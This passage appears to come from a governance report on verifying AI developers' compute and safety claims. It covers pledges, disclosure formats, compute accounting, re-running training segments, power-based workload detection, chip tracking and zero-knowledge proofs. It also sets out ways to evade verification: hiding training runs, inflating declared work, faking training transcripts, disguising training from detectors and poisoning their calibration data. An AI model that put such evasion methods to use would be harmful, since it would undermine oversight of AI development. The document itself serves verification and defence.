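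Outsiders could not check the pledge or the reports because OpenAI had not published the amounts involved. Even with those figures, people could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its promise. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people took it to mean 20% of all its computing power. Quartz, for example, described it as 20% of the company's computing power over the next four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023 and had 500,000 by 2027. The pledge as written would require 10,000 chips, or 2% of the later total, while the popular reading would require 100,000.

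It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The pledge set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have waited until the last year to provide most of the compute, and a team that had received very little after ten months could not prove that the company had broken its promise. OpenAI also did not specify whether safety work by other teams counted.

With the invented figure of 50,000 chips, a version that an assessor could check might read, "Between July 2023 and June 2027, the Superalignment team will use at least 350 million chip-hours, including at least 80 million in each year." A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If OpenAI wanted to keep these amounts secret, it could show them to an assessor at the start and let the assessor publish each year only whether OpenAI was meeting them. The team's leaders would then have had an independent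 answer within 12 months.

### The safety share today

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work, such as alignment research and testing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research compute directed by AI agents, the share was 12%.

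News reports soon misreported these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which misstates both the total that the percentages refer to and the type of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* wrongly described the 12% as the share of research compute that AI agents directed.

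Anthropic's figure excludes the computing that serves customers, so safety research must be a smaller share of the company's total. A single week may also not be typical, particularly if a large training run started just before or after it. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computation than training the largest models, so a low share doesn't prove neglect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have embedded assessors monitor such figures.

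Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the number of chips and hours, but deciding which compute use counts as "safety" is a judgement. Counts of safety staff depend on the same kind of judgement. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an outside estimate that 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies worked full-time on safety. Three of the companies called this too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, but nobody can test that claim without first deciding which work counts as safety.

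### Work that serves both safety and capability

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Research into a model's internal workings can help expose deception or make the model faster. A company that wants to look responsible will tend to describe such work as safety work. Where the law exempts safety work from a compute threshold, the company has a second reason to describe it that way.

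*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. A company would record every job's owner, chips, dates and purpose, then use AI and human reviewers to classify it. About every two weeks, the company would publish each category's share of compute, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. It would choose these projects at random, with bigger ones more likely to be chosen, so readers could judge some of the labels themselves.

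Their example of a disclosure has these shares:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |

From these figures, the company could accurately report a safety share of 4% of all compute, 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if it counted the misuse monitors. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that went to research outside capabilities.

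Counting all mixed work as capability work prevents a company from exaggerating its safety work, but understates that work if the company builds safety into its main training. Reporting mixed work separately would be better. If 3% of a company's research compute went purely to safety and another 9% served both purposes, readers would know that the safety share was between 3% and 12%, depending on the definition. An outside reviewer should still check a sample of the projects labeled purely safety. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capability work. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each safety label in a form that an auditor can examine.

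The source of extra safety compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that can take this compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when they arrive. A published rise in the safety share from 6% to 10% doesn't show which source the company used unless it also publishes its other shares. In the model, a company loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well the safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is another reason to keep mixed work out of a pledge.

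### Publishing less than the full figure

Suppose a company used 5 × 10^25 FLOP last quarter, including 4 × 10^24 on safety, and wants to keep the total secret. It could still publish something useful:

| Form | What it publishes | How the total can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Band | "Between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" | A running total moves into a new band on a known date |
| Yes or no | "We used less than 10^26 FLOP" | People ask again with other limits |
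| Ratio | "8% of our compute went to safety" | Someone learns the safety total |
| Delayed figure | "5 × 10^25 FLOP", a year later | Competitors project past growth forward |
| Index | "140, up from 100 in the previous quarter" | Someone learns the real figure for any one quarter |

The ratio can reveal the company's total compute, although it looks the safest because it contains no amounts. If the company publishes a ratio of 8% and its safety team has reported in its papers that it used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, anyone can divide that by 0.08 to get the total, 5 × 10^25. Rounding gives little protection, since a true ratio anywhere from 7.5 to 8.5% still puts the total between 4.7 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25. Publishing "5 to 10%" instead would put it between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25.

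A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but five well-chosen questions can narrow a total known to be between 10^25 and 10^26 to a range only about 7% wide. The company and the assessor should therefore agree on the limits in advance and refuse to answer questions about any other limits. Yes-or-no answers work best for legal thresholds because the reader only needs to know whether the company is above or below them.

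A compute total can also reveal part of the training recipe. If competitors learn that the invented model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and has 400 billion parameters, they can divide the FLOP by six times the parameter count to get 15 trillion training tokens. A combined total for several companies can also expose one of them, as METR's pooled findings can. Anyone who knows the other companies' totals can subtract them from the combined figure.

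Before releasing a figure, the assessor should list what is already public and calculate what the new figure would add. The assessor can't know everything a competitor knows, so a wide range is safer than a precise ratio.

Reporting less also makes it easier to mislead. The share of compute spent on safety can stay at 8% while capability research grows tenfold, or rise because the company moved capability work to a partner's chips. An index doesn't show whether a company started from a large or a tiny amount. A delayed figure may be published after the company has replaced the model it describes. For a safety pledge, a ratio works better with a yes-or-no statement on whether the absolute amount of safety compute met an agreed minimum.

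### Estimates from outside the company

Cloud providers also hold evidence about a developer's compute. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if they can't see what the chips were used for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on what any single job used. The invented run needs about 25 million chip-hours. If the developer trained the model entirely on rented chips, but its cloud bills for the period cover only 15 million, its claim can't be right. If they cover 60 million, the claim is possible, but the bills don't show what the other 35 million were for. The provider can confirm the hours without revealing the price, which is often confidential.

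For chips the developer owns, purchase and delivery records set a similar limit, though some chips may be in storage or rented to someone else. Power use sets another limit. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and if the servers, network and cooling need as much again, 16,384 of them require about 23 megawatts. Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from grid permits, or from satellite images of its substations and cooling equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so if analysts assume the wrong chip, their compute estimate can be off by a factor of several. Satellite images also don't show whose work the chips are doing.

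Spending is sometimes easier to estimate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Turning dollars into FLOP adds a lot of uncertainty. If all $10 billion had paid for H100s at $2 to $4 an hour, Anthropic would have had 2.5 to 5 billion chip-hours. At 20 to 60% utilisation, that is between 1.8 × 10^27 and 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, a sixfold range. The true uncertainty is greater because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and some of the money paid for other things. The result includes compute for both research and serving customers, so it is little help in estimating the compute used for any particular training run.

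An estimate like this can still reveal more than a company meant to publish. Anthropic's 6% was a share of its research compute, which is only part of the compute it pays for. If the July week was typical and cost was roughly proportional to compute, the company spent at most about $600 million on compute for safety research that quarter.

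## Checking declared compute against total capacity

An assessor can confirm the size of every declared training run and still miss one that the developer left out. Compute accounting can help find such omissions. The assessor works out how much computation the developer's chips could have done in a period, subtracts the declared work, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to matter. Some ordinary claims need this check, such as OpenAI's statement that METR will study its "largest" reinforcement learning run, because an undeclared run could be larger.

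### One month's accounts

The assessor and the developer could proceed as follows:

1. The assessor counts the chips, using purchase records and visits to data centres to compare serial numbers with the developer's list.
2. The assessor calculates what those chips could have done in the period by multiplying their number, peak speed, utilisation and running time.
3. The developer declares every job that ran on the chips, including failed runs, small experiments and the models that serve customers.
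4. The assessor verifies a random sample of the declared jobs.
5. The assessor subtracts the declared work from the capacity and compares the remainder with the smallest run they want to rule out.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them for 30 days (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% utilisation. Their capacity is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

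The developer declares 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the sample checks out. About 9 × 10^24 remains, which is slightly too little for a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold. But the answer changes if the utilisation figure is a little wrong:

| Utilisation | Capacity (FLOP) | Left after the declared 9.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^25 | Nothing: the declared work exceeds capacity by 0.4 × 10^25 |
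| 40% | 10.4 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 11.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Changing the utilisation figure by five percentage points changes the calculated capacity by about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the run the assessor is trying to rule out. Utilisation is also hard to estimate from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

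A developer could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP by spreading it over three months and using only about 3% of its capacity each month. The assessor therefore has to add up the gaps between total capacity and declared compute over as long as a hidden run might last.

The same accounts are much more useful for a higher threshold. Even at 45% utilisation, a hidden run would need the remainder from nearly five such months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

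### Operations the chips repeat

Developers usually declare the operations that training a model requires in theory, but the chips may do more. Recalculating results instead of storing them, called recomputation, can add a third to the total, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP would use 1.33 × 10^25 on the chips. Repeating an eighth of that work after crashes would raise the total to 1.5 × 10^25. An assessor who measured the chips would then find 5 × 10^24 FLOP more than declared, although the developer had hidden nothing. But if the assessor accepts recomputation as an explanation without checking, a dishonest developer can use it to hide other work.

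Baker and colleagues outline three ways to handle this:

- The assessor counts chip-hours and assumes the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. The chips in the example ran for 72 million chip-hours. If 45% is the best achievable utilisation, the declared jobs needed only 59 million, and an honest developer that managed 40% can't explain the other 13 million. The assessor could help it become more efficient, but would then be handing over technology.
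- The assessor estimates the chips' operations from their power use and limits how much repetition the developer may claim. The strictest version bans recomputation, which makes training much less efficient. This approach suits inference better, since inference doesn't normally repeat operations.
- The assessor works out what pattern of power use each declared job should produce, and counts the hours that show it. The developer might be able to fit a job into fewer hours while keeping the pattern.

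The first approach is the most practical because data centres already bill by the chip-hour. Its main drawback is that it can wrongly cast suspicion on inefficient companies, but an assessor can usually clear this up by asking for more records.

### Re-running parts of a training run

To verify a declared training run, the assessor needs evidence that the run happened as described. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted an earlier idea called proof-of-learning, in which the assessor repeats only a few segments:

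1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. It also keeps the training settings and the data in the order it used them. Shavit calls the whole record a training transcript.
2. The developer gives the assessor cryptographic commitments to the transcript, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
3. The assessor picks pairs of neighbouring saved states at random.
4. The developer loads the earlier state of each pair, with the data that came next, into a protected cluster. Both sides trust this cluster, and it has no outside connection. Its chips then repeat that segment of training.
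5. A program compares the result with the later saved state and reports only whether they match.

Let W be the weights the developer saved at the end of a segment and W′ the weights from the re-run. The segment passes if the distance between them, ‖W − W′‖, is below a small tolerance ε. The tolerance is needed because tiny hardware effects make the weights diverge even between two honest runs. If ε is too small, honest developers fail, and if it is too large, a false transcript can pass.

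Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer invented 100 of them. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one invented segment, and re-running the sample takes only 3% of the original computation. The assessor never sees the weights or data. But the developer must store many copies of the model, each possibly terabytes in size, and the protected cluster becomes another place from which someone could steal them.

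A valid transcript proves that one run took place, but not that it was the only one. Shavit therefore proposed that each chip's built-in software record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to each fingerprinted set of weights.

Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 chips like those in the example, with runs limited to 10^25 FLOP. He calculates that inspecting about 770 of the chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The figure of 10 million is probably too low today, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that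 Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

### Attacks on re-running, and repairs

Researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method by the time Shavit wrote. He expected his version to be harder to secure, because a company hiding a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may use more computation to create a fake one than it used for the run.

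Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed and tested several defences, which Baker and colleagues summarise. One is to randomise the model's starting weights and the order of its data in a way the assessor can verify, so the developer can't choose them to produce a planned result. Another is to check that each saved model does unusually well on the data it was just trained on, as a genuine one would. Running checks that need little compute on every segment also helps against a developer that joins pieces of different runs into one transcript, because only the joins are false and a random sample would probably miss them.

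The experiments behind these defences were limited. Random data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it trains, because that data doesn't exist at the start. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers have since made large gains in the later stages of training.

The developer could also write code that loads finished weights hidden in the data instead of calculating them, and re-running that code would reproduce the false result. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring all training code to follow a standard structure that makes such tricks easier to spot, but they list reliable code checks as an unsolved problem.

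With some changes, re-running inference could reproduce the original outputs exactly. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why the same model can give different answers to the same input, and propose a remedy for each. These include having the developer record the random numbers it used, and having the assessor re-run whole batches of requests instead of single ones. Doing the arithmetic in whole numbers removes rounding errors that depend on the order of the calculations. If the outputs match exactly, the assessor no longer needs to allow for small differences, which a cheating developer could exploit. However, the developer has to keep some users' requests for longer, which creates a privacy risk.

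### Inflated declarations

Developers have an obvious reason to understate their computing, but they can also cheat compute accounting by overstating the work they declare. If the developer in the example did 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work but reported 9.5 × 10^25, the exaggeration would hide an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP.

Re-running a job may not expose overstated compute, because it mainly tests whether the calculation gives the declared result. A developer could declare the same job twice, or submit code containing useless operations that its own chips never performed. It could also claim that a large model produced answers it had actually generated with less compute. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for useless operations, and comparing the model's intermediate calculations as well as its answers. They consider useless operations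 the hardest of the three to detect.

The assessor can also compare a model's declared training compute with its performance. A model that supposedly took 10^25 FLOP to train but performs like one trained with a tenth of that deserves a closer look, although bad research can also cause such a gap.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared jobs are accurate, whether they follow the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. Compute accounting addresses only the third, and a cheater will look for whichever question inspectors are worst at answering.

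They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The table gives their view of each layer's readiness in July 2025.

| Layer | What it observes | What could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, models and data on the chip | All of these, if someone breaks the security | Some features exist, but probably can't resist a state; fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips |
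| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Weights and user data, if someone tampers with the tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Clues to a model's design; anything taken from the protected cluster | Can go on existing chips, but the methods of analysis are unfinished |
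| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Secrets outside the agreed topics | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | The same, limited by agreed questions | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked files | Whatever the agency can take | In use already; effectiveness unclear |

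A detailed recording of a chip's signals can reveal sensitive information, even though the sensor layer seems to expose the least. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier research on inferring a neural network's structure from a chip's magnetic field.

The whistleblower layer relies on many people knowing about the developer's work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, any of whom might notice a hidden project. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send all relevant staff on private visits of equal length to a building the inspectors control, so managers can't tell who reported something. Domestic assessments would benefit from the same rule, given the fears that former OpenAI employees described in October. The layer will weaken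 as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what the company is doing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached similar conclusions about timing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. They thought most other methods needed years of research.

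The two reports differ mainly on inspections. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues treat searches for undeclared data centres as a supplement, because a determined state could hide a site underground or underwater. Both can be right, since counting chips in a known data centre is much easier than finding a hidden one.

By June 2026, at least one proposal for network monitoring had become a detailed design, though not yet a working device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors keep only the fingerprints, while the developer keeps the data. The inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and require the developer to show, in a protected cluster, that the matching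 data came from declared work. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records.

The gateway is meant to make it impractical to get a finished model out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop a forbidden run inside. For the gateway to work, guards or cameras must make sure nobody adds another cable or carries out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

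### Telling training from inference

If an agreement limits training but allows companies to run models for customers, inspectors need to know which of the two the chips are being used for. Total power use is a poor guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone can't even distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

Finer measurements are better at detecting AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current of one chip and built a program that recognised training with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen before. In a similar study, Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both teams then tried to disguise the training, and some disguises worked. When they mixed small updates to a model into other work, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48 and 88%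 in Gargiulo and Kulp's. However, a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate again to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises these results and takes the opposite approach. His detector is trained to recognise declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognise forbidden work. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle, while it processed prompts and while it generated text. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

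Kimpson tested a single chip running a tiny model, and didn't let the operator adapt its disguises to the detector. At the false alarm rate in this test, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 8 million false alarms a month. This estimate is rough because it is based on one false alarm, but inspectors would still need a way to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

The detector's accuracy also depends on the recordings it learns from. If they omit a type of declared work, the detector raises constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, so inspectors notice the mistake. But if someone secretly runs training during the recording session, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. In one of Kimpson's tests, a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recordings was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden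 training. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs on the chip while they record it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers whether inspectors could use a single power meter for a whole facility. They would compare the facility's power draw with the draw they would expect from the declared work alone. This would be much cheaper and less intrusive than putting a sensor on every chip, but inspectors would have to distinguish the power used by one training run from the power used by everything else on the site.

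Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because generating attempts is inference and can take up most of the computation. An inspector who counted only the hours that looked like training would badly underestimate the compute used in such a run.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical on some chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the huge amounts of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a single group would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but wouldn't need to see any code.

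### Undeclared chips

A developer could account perfectly for 100,000 chips while leaving out another 10,000 in an undeclared building. At the same speed and utilisation, those 10,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart all favour tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Very few factories can make the necessary advanced chips; Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number and first owner, require owners to report sales and breakages, and ask to see a random selection every year. An owner that couldn't show inspectors a selected chip would have to explain where it went.

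This check is weakest for chips that companies bought before any register existed. Owners could declare them later, but inspectors would have less evidence that the list was complete. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a large data centre, and suppliers of power equipment or cooling may know about a site that isn't on the list. These clues are less useful if a developer spreads its chips over many small sites and connects them for training.

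A developer can also rent chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much computation each cloud provider supplies to each customer, using allocation logs, bills and usage records. The paper proposes this to enforce restrictions on certain customers, but a regulator could use the same audit to check a developer's disclosure. Providers would need to share information, because a customer could otherwise stay below a limit at each of several companies. Sharing records would let every participant, or whoever runs the system, see how much rival providers' customers buy, so a regulator or an independent body should hold them.

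### What a domestic rule needs

The expensive methods are for cases where inspectors can't trust anyone on the other side. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government might control its chip designers, cloud companies and developers, and could order them all to back the same false declaration. Baker and colleagues note that some checks become unnecessary if inspectors can trust one of these parties. For example, inspectors who trust the operation counters built into the chips don't need outside sensors to estimate how much computation the chips did.

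A national regulator is usually in that position. A developer can lie about its compute, but would find it hard to get its chip supplier, cloud provider, electricity company and bank to keep matching false records. The regulator can also demand documents and punish false ones. For a domestic disclosure rule, these checks should usually be enough:

- an inventory of owned and rented chips, which the assessor compares with suppliers' records
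- chip-hours and operation counts from the developer's own systems, with a few site visits
- a list of all large jobs, and a closer look at a random sample
- private interviews, and legal protection for staff who report a missing run

Much of this information already exists. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track compute meticulously because they have to manage costs and reserve hardware months before a large pretraining run. Re-running training segments would be worthwhile only when the records conflict or a lot depends on one figure. The assessor could then re-run them on the developer's own computers, as long as the assessor chooses the segments and watches the process.

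Between rival states, inspectors would also need sensors or network taps that both sides have examined, protected clusters that neither side controls alone, and a record of each chip's movements after it leaves the factory. These methods need the most development.

The wording of a claim can reduce the work further. If a company promises to use at least 80 million chip-hours a year on safety research, an assessor only has to verify enough safety jobs to reach that number. If it promises 20% of its compute, the assessor also needs the total. To check a limit on how many chips a company may own, the assessor has to count the chips but doesn't need to know how they are used. To check a claim that no run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the assessor needs the full accounts and has to search for chips that aren't on the list.

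## Proofs and secure hardware that check data without showing it

Most of the checks described so far require an assessor to read some of the developer's confidential records. With cryptography or secure chips, a calculation can sometimes check the records instead and reveal only the result.

Take a developer that uses a secret AI model to monitor its agents, and claims that this monitor correctly sorts at least 95% of agent actions into harmful and harmless. It won't release the monitor's weights, because attackers could practise against a copy. An assessor has written 1,000 test actions and won't show them to the developer, which could train the monitor on them. The public needs to know only whether the monitor gets at least 950 right. Four tools can help:

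| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What stays hidden | What the assessor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | The weights or the test | A short fingerprint | All of the data | The hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and the test | A proof that the score is high enough | The weights, but the developer sees the test | Mathematics and correct software |
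| Secure multi-party computation | Both, split into random pieces | A pass or a fail | Both | Mathematics, and the developer entering the right model |
| Trusted execution environment | Both, encrypted | A score and a signed message from the chip | Both | The chip's manufacturer |

### Fixing the model and the test in advance

To commit to the monitor, the developer puts the file of weights and a long random number into a hash function, which typically produces a 256-bit string. The developer publishes the string and keeps the file and the number private. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string.

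The random number matters when the data is easy to guess. If the developer committed to a score between 0 and 1,000 without a random number, a competitor could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which matched.

The assessor commits to the test by hashing each of the 1,000 actions with its own random number, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string remains. If the two sides later argue about one action, the assessor can prove that it belonged to the test by revealing it, its random number and ten other hashes. The other 999 actions stay secret.

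If the developer commits to a monitor before it sees any of the test, it can't adjust the monitor to fit the test. But the commitment doesn't show that the monitor works well or that the developer uses it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the calculation itself and proves that it did so correctly without revealing the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a protocol close to this example:

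1. The assessor fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The assessor chooses the test and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the test and commits to the intermediate values in the calculation.
5. The developer proves that the committed weights give an acceptable score on that test, and the assessor checks the proof.

The test stays secret only until the third step. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes the same limit for another proof system, which hides the weights from the assessor but can't hide the input from whoever runs the model. The assessor therefore needs fresh test actions for every check, perhaps from a much larger private collection.

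Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding, which the developer can rewrite as equations between whole numbers. Many of these equations have the form "these billion numbers add up to v". A method called sumcheck proves such a total by treating the numbers as values of a polynomial with many variables. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial in one variable. The assessor checks that it fits the previous round and replies with a random number, which fixes that variable and halves the list. A list of 2^n numbers takes n rounds, so a billion numbers take about 30. At the end, the assessor checks a single value against the commitment.

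A developer that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial and hope that the assessor's random number falls where the false and true ones happen to agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the assessor picks from F possible numbers, the chance that a false total survives n rounds is at most:

n × d / F

With 30 rounds, degree 2 and 2^124 possible numbers, the chance is about 1 in 2^118, which is effectively zero.

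For steps in a model that aren't sums or products, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table both sides have agreed on.

Sumcheck alone would leak a little about the weights in each reply. A zero-knowledge system adds random values that hide this information without breaking the equations. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a fast system without this protection and warns that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

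### How large a model proofs can cover

Producing a proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips specialise in fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the weights. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

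In 2024, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, according to *DiFR* (2025). Proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would have taken about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. To prove training, ZkAudit, also from 2024, needed 328 seconds per step for an image model with only 3.5 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues.

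Anthropic's FlashProve is probably the most capable of the newer systems. Solberg, who built the rival system Sable, reports that FlashProve hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the main weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

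| What the proof covers | System | Parameters | Time to produce | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model | zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass at a time |
| Running a model | FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, checks only the next token |
| Running a model | Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Doesn't fully hide the weights |
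| A score on chosen text | zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens | Adds up tests of separate parts, not a complete proof |
| One LoRA step | VeriLoRA (2025) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s | Most weights stay fixed |
| One full training step | ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | 328 s | Tiny model |

These systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

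The monitor in the example suits FlashProve well because its answer can be a single token, "harmful" or "harmless". Proofs for 1,000 actions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100 chip, or roughly $5 to $10 in rental costs. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same input. A developer could afford that for an occasional test, but hardly for all its customers' requests.

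Proofs are therefore practical now for hidden models that use up to about 16 billion parameters per token, as long as the inputs and answers are short. They are not yet feasible for tests in which an agent works for hours and writes hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software is also new, and in June *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described industry systems for such proofs as early-stage infrastructure.

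Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. At 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds a step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported. They estimate that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At that ratio, proving a 64-day training run on the same chips would take about 175 years. Demonstrations that prove the training of every weight have mostly used models with a few million to tens of millions of parameters. Liang and colleagues therefore prove the finished model's score and leave out how the developer trained it.

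### Calculating on secrets from both sides

Secure multi-party computation could keep the test actions secret from the developer as well. The two sides run the monitor together, and neither sees the other's data.

Each side splits every number it holds into two random pieces and gives one piece to the other. For example, the developer could split a weight of 6 into 41 and −35, and the assessor could split an input of 5 into 90 and −85. To add the two numbers, one side adds 41 and 90 to get 131, and the other adds −35 and −85 to get −120. Neither result means anything alone, but they add up to 11. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that a single piece reveals nothing.) Multiplying is harder and requires the two sides to exchange messages. After the last step, they combine their pieces of the final answer and learn only whether the monitor passed.

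A large model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so the messages quickly become the bottleneck. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, rejects the method for near-term use because of this overhead. The developer could also enter a better monitor than the one it actually uses, unless the calculation checks the weights against an earlier commitment. Outsiders also have no proof that the two sides ran the calculation honestly.

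### Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation

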